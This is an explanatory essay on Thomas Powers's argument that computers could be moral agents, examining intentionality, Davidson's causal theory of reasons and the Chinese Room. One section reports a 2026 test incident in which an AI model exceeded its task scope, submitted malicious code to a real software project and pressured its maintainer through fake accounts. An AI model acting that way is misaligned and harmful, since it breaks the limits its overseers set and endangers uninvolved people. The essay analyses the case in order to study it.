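# Thomas M. Powers on the Moral Agency of Computers

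## The question Powers asks, and his earlier answer with Deborah Johnson

A moral agent is something whose actions people can judge right or wrong as its own. Adult human beings are the standard example. A storm that drowns a sailor is not a moral agent, although it causes the death. Philosophers have argued for several decades over whether computers can be moral agents, because computers can help or hurt people, often without anyone directly operating them. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) argued that a computer could be a moral agent in the full sense if its own beliefs, aims or similar states caused its actions, and that it would need neither consciousness nor human-like intelligence. He expected many philosophers of action to resist this position.

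Thomas M. Powers came to the subject through Kant. His 1995 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin dealt with formalism in Kant's ethics. According to Powers's *Curriculum Vitae*, he then taught philosophy and computer engineering at Santa Clara University and spent 2003 to 2005 as a research fellow in the engineering school of the University of Virginia, where the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson was a professor. He has been at the University of Delaware since 2005 and directs its Center for Science, Ethics and Public Policy. Much of his work is in machine ethics, the study of how machines might reason or behave morally. In 2006 he proposed a machine that would reason on Kantian lines.

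Powers has continued to work on the topic since 2013. The chapter "Artificial Moral Dispositions in Humans and Computers" came out in 2024. "Deontology in AI" followed in 2025, in *A Companion to Applied Philosophy of AI*, edited by Martin Hähnel and Regina Müller. Deontology is the ethics of duties and rules. In July 2026 he gave a talk at the University of Kansas titled "What is 'meaningful human control' in autonomous weapons systems?"

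### The question and its terms

Everyone in this debate accepts that computers can cause harm. In the 2013 paper, Powers asks whether a computer's actions could count as moral actions because of decisions the computer itself made. He complains that other writers have "tended to gloss over" what would have to happen inside the machine for this to be true.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who sees a stranger drowning and jumps in. She is the agent and the stranger is the patient, a term the entry uses for any person, group or thing that an action affects. Powers needs a narrower notion, in which a moral patient is something to which harm matters morally, whether or not it can act morally itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

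Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about, or directed at, something else. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of spiders is about spiders. Both are intentional states because they have content of this kind, as do desires and plans. The term is easily confused with doing things on purpose, but intending to close the window is only one intentional state among many. The weight of a stone is not about anything, so it lacks intentionality. Sentences and maps are about things too, which complicates the case of computers, since computers produce so many of them.

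The question of whether a computer is an agent is easy to confuse with the question of who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the usual conditions for blaming someone: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. These conditions can be hard to apply even when no one disputes whether the machine is an agent. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, and the overdoses contributed to three deaths. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person because software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The difficulty did not come from supposing that the machine had decided anything. The two questions are still related because, as Tollon notes in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, moral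 agency is what makes someone eligible for praise or blame. But someone eligible for blame may not deserve it, and even if a computer did turn out to be a moral agent, its makers could still have been negligent.

Whether we would owe such a computer anything is a separate question. In an abstract for *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers describe colleagues who did not separate these issues. They thought a computer with the right kind of intelligence would be a moral agent both in that we would hold it responsible for its deeds and in that we would hesitate to turn it off. The hesitation concerns the computer as a moral patient. In 2013 Powers distinguishes agents from patients, and he thinks a computer could well be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

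### A tax program as a surrogate

Powers illustrates what he and Johnson had in mind with tax-preparation software. A user types in her wages, her mortgage interest and the number of her children. The program then does work she would have paid an accountant to do a generation earlier. It applies the tax rules, works out which deductions she can claim and files the return. If it does this well, she gets a refund, and if it leaves out some income, she may face a penalty.

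Johnson and Powers observe that the usual picture of moral agency is of an individual who has a first-person point of view and pursues his or her own desires within the limits of morality. The tax program has no evident desires, so on this picture it would not count as a moral agent. But much of human moral life does not fit the picture either. A lawyer, stockbroker or performer's manager pursues a client's desires, under the special duties of a role. Johnson and Powers call this surrogate agency and propose it as the model for thinking about computers.

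The chapter appeared in print in 2008 and online in 2009. In its published summary, Johnson and Powers (2009) say other writers had assumed that a computer could be a moral agent only if it were a moral person, and that this would require something comparable to human intelligence, rationality or consciousness. They hope their model of surrogate agency will let people discuss the morality of computers without first settling whether computers have any of these.

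The tax program does resemble an accountant. Both use information that the client supplies to work towards an outcome she wants, and she expects both to keep within certain limits. Neither needs her approval for every line of the form. Tollon makes the same point with share trading. An investor used to telephone a broker, who found a seller. Now she enters an order on a platform, and computers do the rest within set parameters, with no human operator specifying each step. The purpose of the trade has not changed. It is less clear which machines belong to this class. Powers counts even search engines as surrogates, while Tollon uses a search engine to illustrate the weaker agency of artifacts that merely make a causal difference alongside human beings.

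The comparison is weaker when it comes to information. An accountant who never asks whether a child was born during the year has done the job badly, because finding out is often part of the job. Johnson and Powers think that with a program, the adequacy of the information depends on both the program and its user, because someone must have written the right question into the program and the user must answer it correctly. Confidentiality raises a similar problem. A competent accountant can tell when a government office may see a client's papers and when a marketing firm may not. Johnson and Powers leave open whether a program can "know" this, and they put the verb in quotation marks.

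Law and custom set standards of diligence and authority for human surrogates, and a client can sue an agent who falls below them. Johnson and Powers conclude that people should develop such standards for computer agents too, perhaps before anyone uses the programs. This proposal is sensible and does not depend on any view about minds. For example, a rule that tax software must ask about new dependants would protect users whether or not the software has a mind.

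Accountability is harder. Johnson and Powers ask whether surrogates who carry out a client's wishes escape moral responsibility for the result, and whether, in the case of computers, the program, its designers or both should answer for it. The first question is fairly easy for an accountant. Helping a client hide income is wrong even if the client asked for it, and the accountant could have refused. But this is because the accountant is a person as well as a surrogate. Johnson and Powers grant that human surrogates have a personal interest in fulfilling their role. An accountant would still be a moral agent without the role, but a tax program without its role is not obviously one. So the parallel gives good reason to think that programs now do jobs which carry moral duties when people do them, but it does not show that the duties have passed to the program.

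In a 2005 article, Johnson and Powers had instead described a form of agency that belongs jointly to a technology, its designer and its user. They called what the three do together Technological Moral Action. Suppose the tax return understates the user's income because she mistyped a figure, the designers left out a check that would have caught the mistake, and the program computed and filed the result. On the 2005 account, the user, the designers and the program perform the action together. Johnson kept this idea in *Computer systems* (2006) and concluded that we should morally evaluate all three: designer, artifact and user. This approach fits the Therac-25 far better than a search for one guilty person. It also makes the computer part of an action without requiring it to make decisions of its own.

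### What changed in 2013

Johnson and Powers described the surrogate comparison as part of a larger project to show that technological artifacts have a kind of intentionality, whether or not they are intelligent or conscious. They meant that artifacts are directed at human capabilities and behavior. The screens of a tax program, for example, suit what an ordinary taxpayer can read and is likely to know. Johnson and Powers explained this by saying that artifacts carry the intentional states of their designers. In 2013 Powers still accepted this for artifacts in general, but he added in a note that his new position "goes well beyond that claim" because he thought computers could also have intentional states of their own.

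That addition is the only departure from the joint work, but it is a large one. In the joint work, the tax program either acts for the user or forms one part of a larger agent. The 2013 question is whether anything in the program was its own reason for entering the figure it did. Powers doesn't answer that question for tax software, and when he speaks of genuine moral agents he mostly means future systems.

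In the published summary of the 2008 chapter, Johnson and Powers say they want "to reveal the moral agency of computers", which sounds very much like Powers's 2013 thesis. Yet Powers writes in another note that he and Johnson did not contend in either the 2005 article or the 2008 chapter that computers are genuine moral agents. The two statements are compatible if "moral agency" in 2008 meant the agency of someone who fills a role for others, and "genuine" marks what Powers later added.

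The new position grew only partly out of the old one. In his opening acknowledgements, Powers traces some of the paper's views to the joint work and others to "Intentionality and Moral Agency in Computers", a talk he gave at a conference in Pavia in June 2004, before any of the joint papers had appeared. The talk's title already pairs the two ideas on which the 2013 argument rests. But Powers does not specify which views date from the talk, so it would be rash to conclude that he already believed in genuine computer agents in 2004.

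In 2005, Johnson and Powers also wrote an unpublished manuscript that set out the standard conditions for an action to be open to moral evaluation. The agent must have internal mental states, including an intention to act; those states must cause outward behavior; and the behavior must have an effect in the world, on a patient that it can help or harm. Johnson used these conditions in her 2006 paper to argue that computers are not moral agents, because they fail the condition about mental states. Powers starts from very similar ideas in 2013 and reaches the opposite conclusion. Their disagreement is therefore quite narrow and concerns what internal states a computer could have.

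Powers thinks most of the literature has approached this point from the wrong direction. He sorts the usual arguments into two views. The Domain-Function view starts from the work computers do. Technical abilities such as navigation, diagnosis and speech recognition have let them take on tasks in warfare, finance, medicine, transport and policing, increasingly without supervision. The Simulacrum view starts from the likeness between computers and human moral agents. Under a suitable philosophical interpretation, the same abilities begin to look like human autonomy, intentionality, responsibility and sensitivity to values. Powers chose the name "Simulacrum" because most writers still expect computers to remain inferior copies of human adults. Authors often combine the two views, and they reach different conclusions. Johnson takes the growing importance of computers seriously but still denies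 that they are moral agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors stress what computers do and accept that something can be a moral agent without intentionality.

Powers argues against the Domain-Function view with a comparison to hiring. When an employer has to fill a completely new position, an applicant's important past jobs and remarkable skills are relevant, but they do not guarantee that the applicant can do the job. Similarly, the importance of a computer's tasks does not settle whether it acts for reasons. Powers also sees a practical danger, since arguments from economy and efficiency can lead people to put computers into critical work before the computers have the safety and moral discernment that we would expect of the best human agents.

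Powers objects to the Simulacrum view because a good copy of moral agency would still be a copy. He holds that if computers become moral agents, their actions will be "moral actions proper". This objection is less clear-cut than his first, because he requires intentionality but also lists it among the likenesses that impress Simulacrum writers. He must be rejecting the step from resemblance to agency. A computer might behave much like a conscientious person without having reasons of its own, and another might have such reasons but resemble us in hardly any other way.

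## When a computer kills a person: Powers's conditions for moral agency

Powers assembles his definition of a moral agent from four older accounts of agency. He thinks they overlap and build on one another, so he starts with the broadest and adds to it.

The causal account of agency is the widest. A causal agent is whatever brings about an outcome, alone or together with other necessary factors. Courts rely on this idea when they ask what led to an injury. An earthquake is a causal agent, and people sometimes "blame" it for deaths, but this is not moral blame, which typically requires that someone broke a norm.

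Aristotle added deliberation. He counted reason among the causes of things, along with nature, necessity and chance, and observed that people deliberate about what they can achieve by their own efforts. An agent in his sense acts voluntarily after deliberating, and this deliberation must be sensitive to the particular facts. He called this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

Kant replaced deliberation with practical reason. He held that reason can override a person's inclinations and the pressure of circumstances, and move the person to act. A hungry man, for example, can leave someone else's bread alone because taking it would be wrong. Kant called this autonomy and thought that autonomous agents have a special dignity. Powers keeps the independence from inclination but leaves out the dignity, which would have made every moral agent a moral patient as well.

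According to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a reason for acting consists of a pro attitude and a belief. To have a pro attitude is to favor actions of a certain kind, whether from a lifelong principle or a passing whim. Suppose Smith embraces Jones. Smith favors actions that make him appear warm and inviting, and he believes that embracing Jones would be such an action. Davidson calls this pair of states the primary reason for the embrace and holds that it causes the embrace. Smith must also intend to act, and he could cite all these states if someone asked him why he did it.

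With these parts in place, Powers states his definition. He leaves open which things are moral patients, because moral theories disagree about that. A is a moral agent just in case A acts from its own reasons to cause harm or benefit to a moral patient P. This comes to four conditions:

- A has a reason, made up of intentional states such as a desire, a belief and an intention.
- The reason is A's own.
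- The reason causes what A does.
- What A does harms or benefits a moral patient.

The hardest question in the paper is whether a computer's states could ever be its own. The killing of Jones tests the other three conditions.

### Smith, Jones and the power surge

In Powers's example, Smith wants to kill Jones. He has beliefs about where the weapon is and how hard he must strike, and as he swings he intends to bring it down on Jones's head. Smith had a reason of his own, the reason caused the swing, and the swing killed Jones, a moral patient, so all four conditions hold.

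Now suppose Smith has no wish to hurt anyone, but trips while carrying a blunt object and hits Jones with it. The blow may be just as deadly, and Smith is still its causal agent. But no desire or intention of his explains the blow, so he had no reason that could have caused it. Powers thinks this would "probably" rule out moral agency. He hedges because Smith may have been grossly negligent in how he carried the object.

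The hedge shows that the definition is ambiguous. A negligent Smith still did something for a reason. Perhaps he balanced the object on his shoulder to keep his hands free. He meets the definition if it requires only that he acted for a reason and the act hurt someone, but not if he had to be aiming at the harm. Davidson's best-known example involves the same distinction. A man flips a switch to light a room and also alerts a prowler. Speaks (2004), in course notes titled *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains that the man turned on the light intentionally because he wanted to, but he neither wanted to alert the prowler nor knew that he would.

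Powers's phrase "to cause harm or benefit" suggests that the agent must aim at the harm. But a few lines later he writes that a computer's agency becomes moral agency when behavior caused by reasons has "morally relevant effects on patients", which requires only that the behavior cause the harm. This looser condition is better because people judge careless acts to be wrong. It also covers a driver who hits a child she could not have seen run out. She acted for a reason and caused harm, but she may not deserve any blame.

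Powers next imagines that a computer causes Jones's death. It contains representations of Jones's location, of the proposition that "Jones is to be killed", and of the command to use lethal force against him. These correspond fairly well to Smith's belief, desire and intention. If they caused the lethal behavior, and the software was working normally, without a bug, Powers says we would be tempted to attribute moral agency to the computer as a whole. The computer's level of intelligence does not matter at this point. One might still doubt that the reason is the computer's own, since "Jones is to be killed" could simply record somebody else's order.

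In the last version, an electrical surge switches a series of gates in a way the software does not control, and Jones dies. Powers would not attribute agency here. If the computer had no representations of Jones, the case is like the one where Smith trips. But suppose it already had all three and was about to act on them when the surge fired the weapon a second early. The computer then had a reason to kill Jones, and Jones died in a way that matched the reason, but the reason did not cause his death.

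Davidson insisted on causes because a person can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. A woman may want to please her mother by visiting, but visit only because she needs to borrow the car. Davidson could find no good way to explain the difference between the two reasons except that one caused the visit and the other did not. So a computer whose internal states match its behavior without causing it would not satisfy the definition.

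Even causation is not quite enough, as Speaks shows with another of Davidson's examples. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be if he loosened his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken. His desire and belief caused a movement that achieved what he wanted, but he never chose to let go. The reason has to cause the act in the right way, and it is difficult to say what the right way is. Suppose, similarly, that processing the goal of killing Jones overheats one of the computer's components, which fails and releases the weapon. The computer's states would have caused the death, but the computer would not have acted.

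Speaks mentions a proposal that the reason must keep guiding the movement and that further results must come about according to the agent's plan. A computer that tracked Jones as he walked and corrected its aim would pass this test, and the overheated one would fail it. Powers's requirement that the software work normally serves roughly the same purpose, but less precisely. If a bug made the computer mistake Jones for a wolf, it would still have fired for a reason, like a hunter who mistakes a man for a deer. Only a bug that bypasses the computer's reasons should count against its agency. Davidson claimed to give only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. Powers's "just in case" makes his conditions sufficient too, so he needs an account of the right kind of causation, which the paper does not give.

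### Small children and practical wisdom

Powers says it would be "very strange" to call small children moral agents. He supposes that they have intentional states, but he thinks they lack "the rational capability for full agency". Yet a small child can meet the definition of a moral agent. Suppose a three-year-old wants the toy her brother is holding and hits him because she believes that will make him let go. Her pro attitude, belief and intention cause the blow, and the blow hurts a moral patient.

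The definition does not mention rational capability. Powers may have considered it part of acting from reasons, because just after the definition he describes agents as acting after deliberation, or through practical reason that can be independent of inclination. Perhaps the three-year-old cannot yet hold back when she wants the toy badly enough. That would exclude her, but also the computer that kills Jones, at least as Powers describes it. The computer has a location, a goal and a command, and nothing in the story allows it to question the goal. If children fail because they cannot reason well enough, it is also hard to see why intelligence should be irrelevant for the computer.

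Powers could reply that moral agency comes in degrees, as the word "full" suggests. The child and the computer that kills would then both be moral agents to some extent. This is probably the simplest way to fix the argument, but it makes the conclusion about computers less striking.

Powers may set a further condition in the paragraph that opens his discussion of agency. He writes that future computers will be able to "recognize and value real beings as separate from them", will acknowledge that these beings are moral patients, and so will be able to protect them. In his conclusion he calls this ability the crucial step towards moral agency. At most, this means that an agent must be able to value others. He cannot mean that it must value the particular patient it affects, because Smith does not value Jones's life, and a definition that excluded murderers would be useless.

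Powers's supporting argument establishes less than that. He says an agent must represent patients before they can become part of its reasons. The lethal computer represents Jones, but it could represent a fence post in the same way. The definition would be better if it also required that the agent can represent others as beings whose harm matters, and that this can affect what it decides. It still would not clearly exclude small children, since a three-year-old who sees her brother crying may well bring him a blanket.

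Another option is to require some of Aristotle's practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which small children clearly lack. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that a machine could not have it. They follow Aristotle in separating good character, a settled habit of reacting well, from full moral virtue, which also requires practical wisdom. They grant for the sake of argument that an AI system could acquire something like the habit, for example by training on many praiseworthy decisions until it handled new cases acceptably. They call this nice teenager level morality, because a well-meaning adolescent wants to do the right thing but cannot always tell what it is.

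*Phronesis* includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. Groff and Symons hold that neither a set of if-then rules, however long, nor generalization from past cases could capture this. In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. A wise adult might judge that he may break the promise. A machine would need a way to rank two different kinds of value. If its makers taught it the ranking with another set of training examples, the same question would arise about that set.

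This regress is less damaging than it looks, because people also learn to rank values from upbringing and experience, without a master rule, and a trained system need not contain any rule that its makers could write down. Groff and Symons rely on a deeper claim, that *phronesis* is a power whose exercise no one can describe in terms of regular sequences. Powers assumes that whatever made human beings moral agents is entirely material and obeys the laws of physics, and he infers that no ability is in principle beyond a computer. Anyone who agrees with him will want more than Aristotle's description of *phronesis* before concluding that machines cannot have it.

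Even if Groff and Symons are right that machines cannot be wise, plenty of moral agents are not wise either. Cruel or foolish adults are moral agents, and so are nice teenagers, whom parents and courts hold to account, if less strictly. A machine at that level could therefore meet Powers's definition. Their argument would defeat him only if he required practical wisdom in order to exclude small children. According to Groff and Symons, Aristotle thought that young people were not yet capable of such deliberation because it is difficult even for adults, so the requirement would exclude teenagers too.

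### An AI model and a real software project

These conditions can be tried on a real system involved in an incident in July 2026. The application is not Powers's own, since his paper appeared thirteen years earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world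 harm resulted.

The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this mattered by replaying the case in a simulation. They gave the model an edited summary of its earlier work, with up to sixteen added clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The clarifications did not lower the rate of attack, and with all sixteen included, the model continued in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers separately asked it about the attack, it increasingly answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task.

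If one grants that the model's states were its own, it seems to have had a primary reason. It was trying to solve the challenge, it treated the attack as a means of doing so, and it pursued the attack over many steps. But if its belief that the maintainer was simulated had been part of the reason for the attack, correcting that belief should have made some difference. Like the woman who visits her mother, the model may have had a reason that was not the reason why it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors conclusions that allow it to complete the task. The evidence is not decisive, because in some replays the model went on treating the maintainer as simulated despite the corrections, and the researchers warn that its written reasoning may not faithfully show what drives its behavior.

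The lack of harm is a problem for Powers's wording. If moral agency requires an actual effect on a patient, the model might not count as a moral agent simply because its attack failed. Smith wouldn't count either if he swung at Jones and missed, which would be odd. The definition works better if a moral agent is something *able* to harm or benefit patients for its own reasons, because then a failed attempt can still be evidence of agency. The model also wasn't aiming to harm the maintainer. The attack was a means to a flag in a security exercise, so the model fits the definition only if Powers does not require an agent to aim at the harm.

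The model's answers show that it could represent the maintainer as someone an attack would hurt. Attacking anyway does not count against its agency, since a person who knows his victim is real and goes ahead is a standard example of a moral agent doing wrong. It would count against the model if facts about other people could never affect what it did. In these replays, information about the person it would harm never stopped the attack. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack to the sixteen clarifications, the model continued in only three of 25 runs.

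## Whether a computer's reasons can be its own: the shovel, the chess program and the child

If a programmer put the proposition "Jones is to be killed" into the computer that kills Jones, one could say that the reason for the killing was the programmer's and that the computer only carried it, as an envelope carries a threat. Powers raises this objection himself. The computer works on rules and commands that people created outside it and imposed on it, so perhaps it "couldn't have done otherwise". Since Powers defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons, he has to explain how a programmed state could belong to the computer.

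Powers begins with much simpler objects. Someone who designs a shovel has to know roughly how big a human hand is, and this knowledge shapes the handle. Powers says that the handle is therefore "about" the hand. A piece of driftwood might fit the hand just as well, but nobody meant it to, so a bad fit would not be a mistake as it would be with the handle. Powers calls this kind of content external intentionality. Sentences, maps and warnings on a computer screen have it too. This part of his view is fairly safe, because the content comes from the designer and he does not attribute any beliefs to the shovel.

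An internal intentional state belongs to the agent and can be part of its reasons. The word "internal" is a little misleading, because something can be inside an agent without belonging to it in this sense. A courier may carry a sealed letter all day, but its message explains nothing he does. Similarly, "Jones is to be killed" could be stored in a computer's memory without explaining anything the computer does.

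Powers thinks the philosopher John Haugeland's distinction between derivative and original intentionality comes close to what he needs. A state's intentionality is derivative if the state borrows its content from something else, as a road sign does from the people who put it up and read it, and original if it does not. Powers keeps his own terms, but he writes in a note that he sees no reason why internal and original intentionality must differ, and that he does not think this matters for his view.

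### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that computers have only borrowed content comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. By following the book, he passes out strings that are correct answers. He seems to understand Chinese but does not understand a word. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program, because a computer, as a computer, has nothing the man lacks.

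Powers replies that the argument misses the point of his distinction, which concerns the machine's internal states, not the sentences it generates for users. In his view, these states emerge from the computer's hardware and software and could have meaning for it regardless of what the words on the screen mean to it.

This reply doesn't go far enough, because Searle's argument, if it works for outputs, also works for internal states. The book could tell the man in the room to write some Chinese characters on scratch paper and consult them ten steps later. These notes stay inside the room and affect what he does next, but he understands them no better than the answers he slips under the door.

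Powers could have given a better answer. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a text from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, discusses a version of Searle's Chinese room in which the man carries out the whole process in his head. It calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process Dr. Jekyll. Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Dr. Jekyll does, provided that "certain other conditions for understanding" hold. Powers could say something similar about the computer that kills Jones, since he would attribute agency to the whole computer and not to any one circuit. But this reply shows only that Searle may have looked for understanding in the wrong place. Whether the process understands Chinese still depends on those other conditions.

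Insisting that human beings are machines too does not help Powers much either. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, opens with a passage in which Searle says the same thing. Searle thought that machines can obviously think, because we are such machines, and that an artifact could too if it duplicated the relevant causes. He denied only that running the right program is enough. So materialism lets Powers hope that some artificial device could have reasons of its own, but gives him no grounds to think that good programming would produce them.

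### What could count as evidence

Powers then asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it, and he "can think of none". He adds that we have no better evidence about other people's internal states. When Smith tells the police why he struck Jones, his statement is an external intentional state, like a sentence on a screen. Only Smith has direct access to his reasons. Powers concludes that we cannot demand an inspection of a computer's inner states before we call it a moral agent, because no human could pass the same inspection.

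This complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it gives no positive support to the claim that computers have reasons. If we had no good evidence that the shape of a shovel's handle is meaningless to the shovel, nobody would take that as evidence that it is meaningful. We also have more to go on with Smith than his words. He has a brain like ours and grew up much as we did, and each of us knows from our own case that such a creature can have reasons. We can also watch what he does, and sometimes we believe his conduct over his testimony. When a computer prints "I wanted to help", we have its statement but lack most of this other evidence.

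Powers also treats "not meaningful to it" as if it meant the same as "not the states that caused it to act". Engineers can often test whether a state caused an action, far more easily in a computer than in a person. For example, if a chess program has recorded a bishop on a certain square, an engineer can change only that entry and see whether the program chooses a different move. The Mythos 5 replays were a cruder test of the same kind, and they suggested that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not cause its attack. These tests don't show whether a state that did cause an action meant anything to the machine.

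Gudmunsen agrees with Powers that moral agents need internal intentional states but is much more hopeful about finding them. Gudmunsen argues that, on most theories, what a state is about depends on the structure, makeup or history of the thing that has it, all of which people can investigate. Gudmunsen favors functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever state does the job of a belief. Suppose a warehouse robot builds a map from its camera images, corrects the map when someone moves a shelf and uses it to choose a route. A functionalist would say that the robot literally has beliefs about the shelves. Gudmunsen concludes that artificial systems routinely have intentional states, although in 2023 none yet responded to moral reasons well enough to be a moral agent.

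This is the kind of positive case Powers needs, but it changes his question slightly. Gudmunsen says a system has external intentionality when it is useful to explain its behavior by beliefs and desires. Powers's shovel would not qualify, since nobody explains a shovel's behavior that way. For a functionalist, once a state has been shown to function as a belief, there is no further question about whether it is meaningful *to* the computer. Someone who found the Chinese Room convincing will think this leaves out what is in dispute.

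### The brain scan, and how a reason could cause anything

A critic might still object that an engineer who inspected every gate and line of code would find voltages and instructions but no reasons. Powers answers with a thought experiment in which researchers scan the brain of a man who has behaved strangely and tell him that the images explain what he did. Powers disagrees, because the man's brain states are not his reasons. He and others make sense of his behavior by talking about beliefs, desires and plans, which belong to a different level of explanation from neurophysiology.

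The case answers the critic, because if nobody can read a man's reasons off his neurons, failing to find reasons among a computer's gates proves very little. But the case can't show that the computer has reasons at some other level. Someone who examined a thunderstorm with instruments would find no reasons either, and a thunderstorm has none.

The case also raises a problem for Powers's definition, which requires that the reason cause the action. He calls a reason "an abstraction outside of the material realm" and denies that a computer's internal states are identical to states of its hardware and software. But the electrical events in the computer are already enough to fire the weapon. If the reason is something beyond those events, it's hard to see how it helps cause the firing.

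Davidson, from whom Powers takes the causal condition, avoided this problem by holding that each mental event is a physical event. On his view, when Smith comes to want Jones dead, that change is an event in Smith's brain. People can describe the event in terms of reasons or, if they know enough, neurons, and it has the same effects either way. Davidson did not expect strict laws to connect the two kinds of description, so he could agree with Powers that neuroscience will not replace talk of reasons.

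Powers could adopt this view with fairly little change to his own. The content "Jones is to be killed" is an abstraction, like a number, and causes nothing. But coming to have that content as a goal is an event, and it could be the same event as a change in a brain or a circuit. Powers already says that having reasons depends on physical states, so he would only need to withdraw his denial that the two are identical.

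Even then, a physical state might cause an action without the state's meaning making any difference. *It Is What You Think* recounts that Jerry Fodor named this problem "epiphobia". If someone throws a brick with the word "peace" painted on it through a window, the word does not help break the glass. Likewise, the voltages that stand for Jones's position might aim the weapon only because of their size and timing.

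One plausible answer is that if Jones had stood somewhere else, the voltages would have been different and the weapon would have pointed somewhere else. So the fact that the voltages track Jones helps explain where the shot went. This answer works equally well for brains and computers, but it favors a computer that finds Jones with its own camera. If somebody typed in his coordinates, the voltages track Jones only through that person, and we can again suspect that their meaning comes from someone other than the computer.

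### Simon's machines and Haugeland's condition

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that some computers already had intentions of their own. Powers cites two examples Simon gave in 1996. A self-steering vehicle creates internal symbols for features of the landscape, interprets them and uses them to steer, and Simon says it intends to stay on the road. A chess computer forms an internal representation of the pieces, and Simon says its moves show "quite clearly" that it "intends to beat its opponent".

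The vehicle is the stronger example, because its symbols change when the road bends, whether or not anyone is reading them. A chess program that receives its opponent's moves as typed text has no such contact with a board. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow. The person would not need to know that the game was chess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One may then wonder what, other than the people who set up the game, makes the symbols stand for bishops and rooks.

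Simon's evidence that the chess computer has an intention is that it plays as if it wanted to win. This is a good reason to *treat* it as wanting to win. *Computational Intentionality*, a 2022 paper, makes the same point about AlphaGo, which played Lee Se-dol at the board game Go. Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do, and for this purpose it did not matter whether anything inside the program resembled a desire. But Powers explicitly rejects the idea that a useful interpretation is enough for agency. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Veit (2022) recalls Haugeland's observation that one can credit even a mousetrap with the desire to kill a mouse and the belief that one is within reach.

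Haugeland's condition for original intentionality is much stricter. In the passage Powers quotes, a thing must be able to think about itself and its own thoughts, the thoughts of others, the difference between truth and error, or norms and values. Any one of these is enough, but an ordinary chess program seems capable of none of them. It calculates what its opponent might play without representing what the opponent thinks. When a deeper search shows that an attractive move loses a rook, it replaces one score with another without representing the old score as a mistake. It makes only legal moves but has no thoughts about rules. Simon's vehicle might come a little closer if it compared two sensors and learned to discount one of them, since it would then be treating some of its own readings as false.

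Powers accepts Haugeland's condition and argues that it also holds in reverse, so that nothing can think about norms and values unless it has original intentionality. He argues this because norms and values concern moral patients, and an agent has to represent patients before it can reason about them. But a list of hospital patients also represents them, and its content is entirely borrowed, so the need to represent patients doesn't show that original intentionality is required. And if thinking about norms and having original intentionality each require the other, a computer can't gain original intentionality through norms unless it acquires both together. That may be possible, but Powers doesn't say how the process would start.

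Drawing on both Simon and Haugeland creates a problem for Powers. He does not say that Simon is right, but he offers the examples as grounds for not dismissing a computer's states as "artificial" or derived. If Simon is right, a machine needs little to have internal intentionality. A self-steering vehicle that hit a pedestrian while following the road would have been acting from its own reasons, and on the looser reading of Powers's definition it was already a moral agent in the 1990s. This is awkward for a paper that mostly places such agents in the future. If Haugeland is right, the chess computer has no reasons of its own, the vehicle probably has none either, and Powers has no existing example.

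So it matters whether intentionality can be internal without being original. The chess program's representations are inside it and cause its moves, but their content still seems to come from outside it. Powers has to decide whether such states are the program's own.

"The Intentionality All-Stars", Haugeland's paper, also surveys rival theories. Veit places Haugeland among the philosophers who trace original intentionality to the shared practices of a community. On this view, asocial robots lack original intentionality, as do animals and human beings who have grown up in isolation. A computer that always operated alone in a weapons system would lack it too, however sophisticated its states were, while a less sophisticated computer that took part in human life might qualify.

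### Robby the robot

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that functionalism cannot even determine what a robot's states are about. In his story, set in 2050, John builds a robot, Robby, to mine a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where the sensors that used to pick out C1 happen to pick out a valuable solvent, C2. Robby keeps reporting that it has found C1, so John installs a cheap translator between its language system and its voice, so that everyone hears "C2", and another behind its microphones, so that Robby still "hears" C1.

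If the translators are parts of Robby, it now wants C2 and says so, but if they are gadgets that John has attached to it, it still wants C1. Anderson argues that a functional theory has no principled way to choose between these descriptions.

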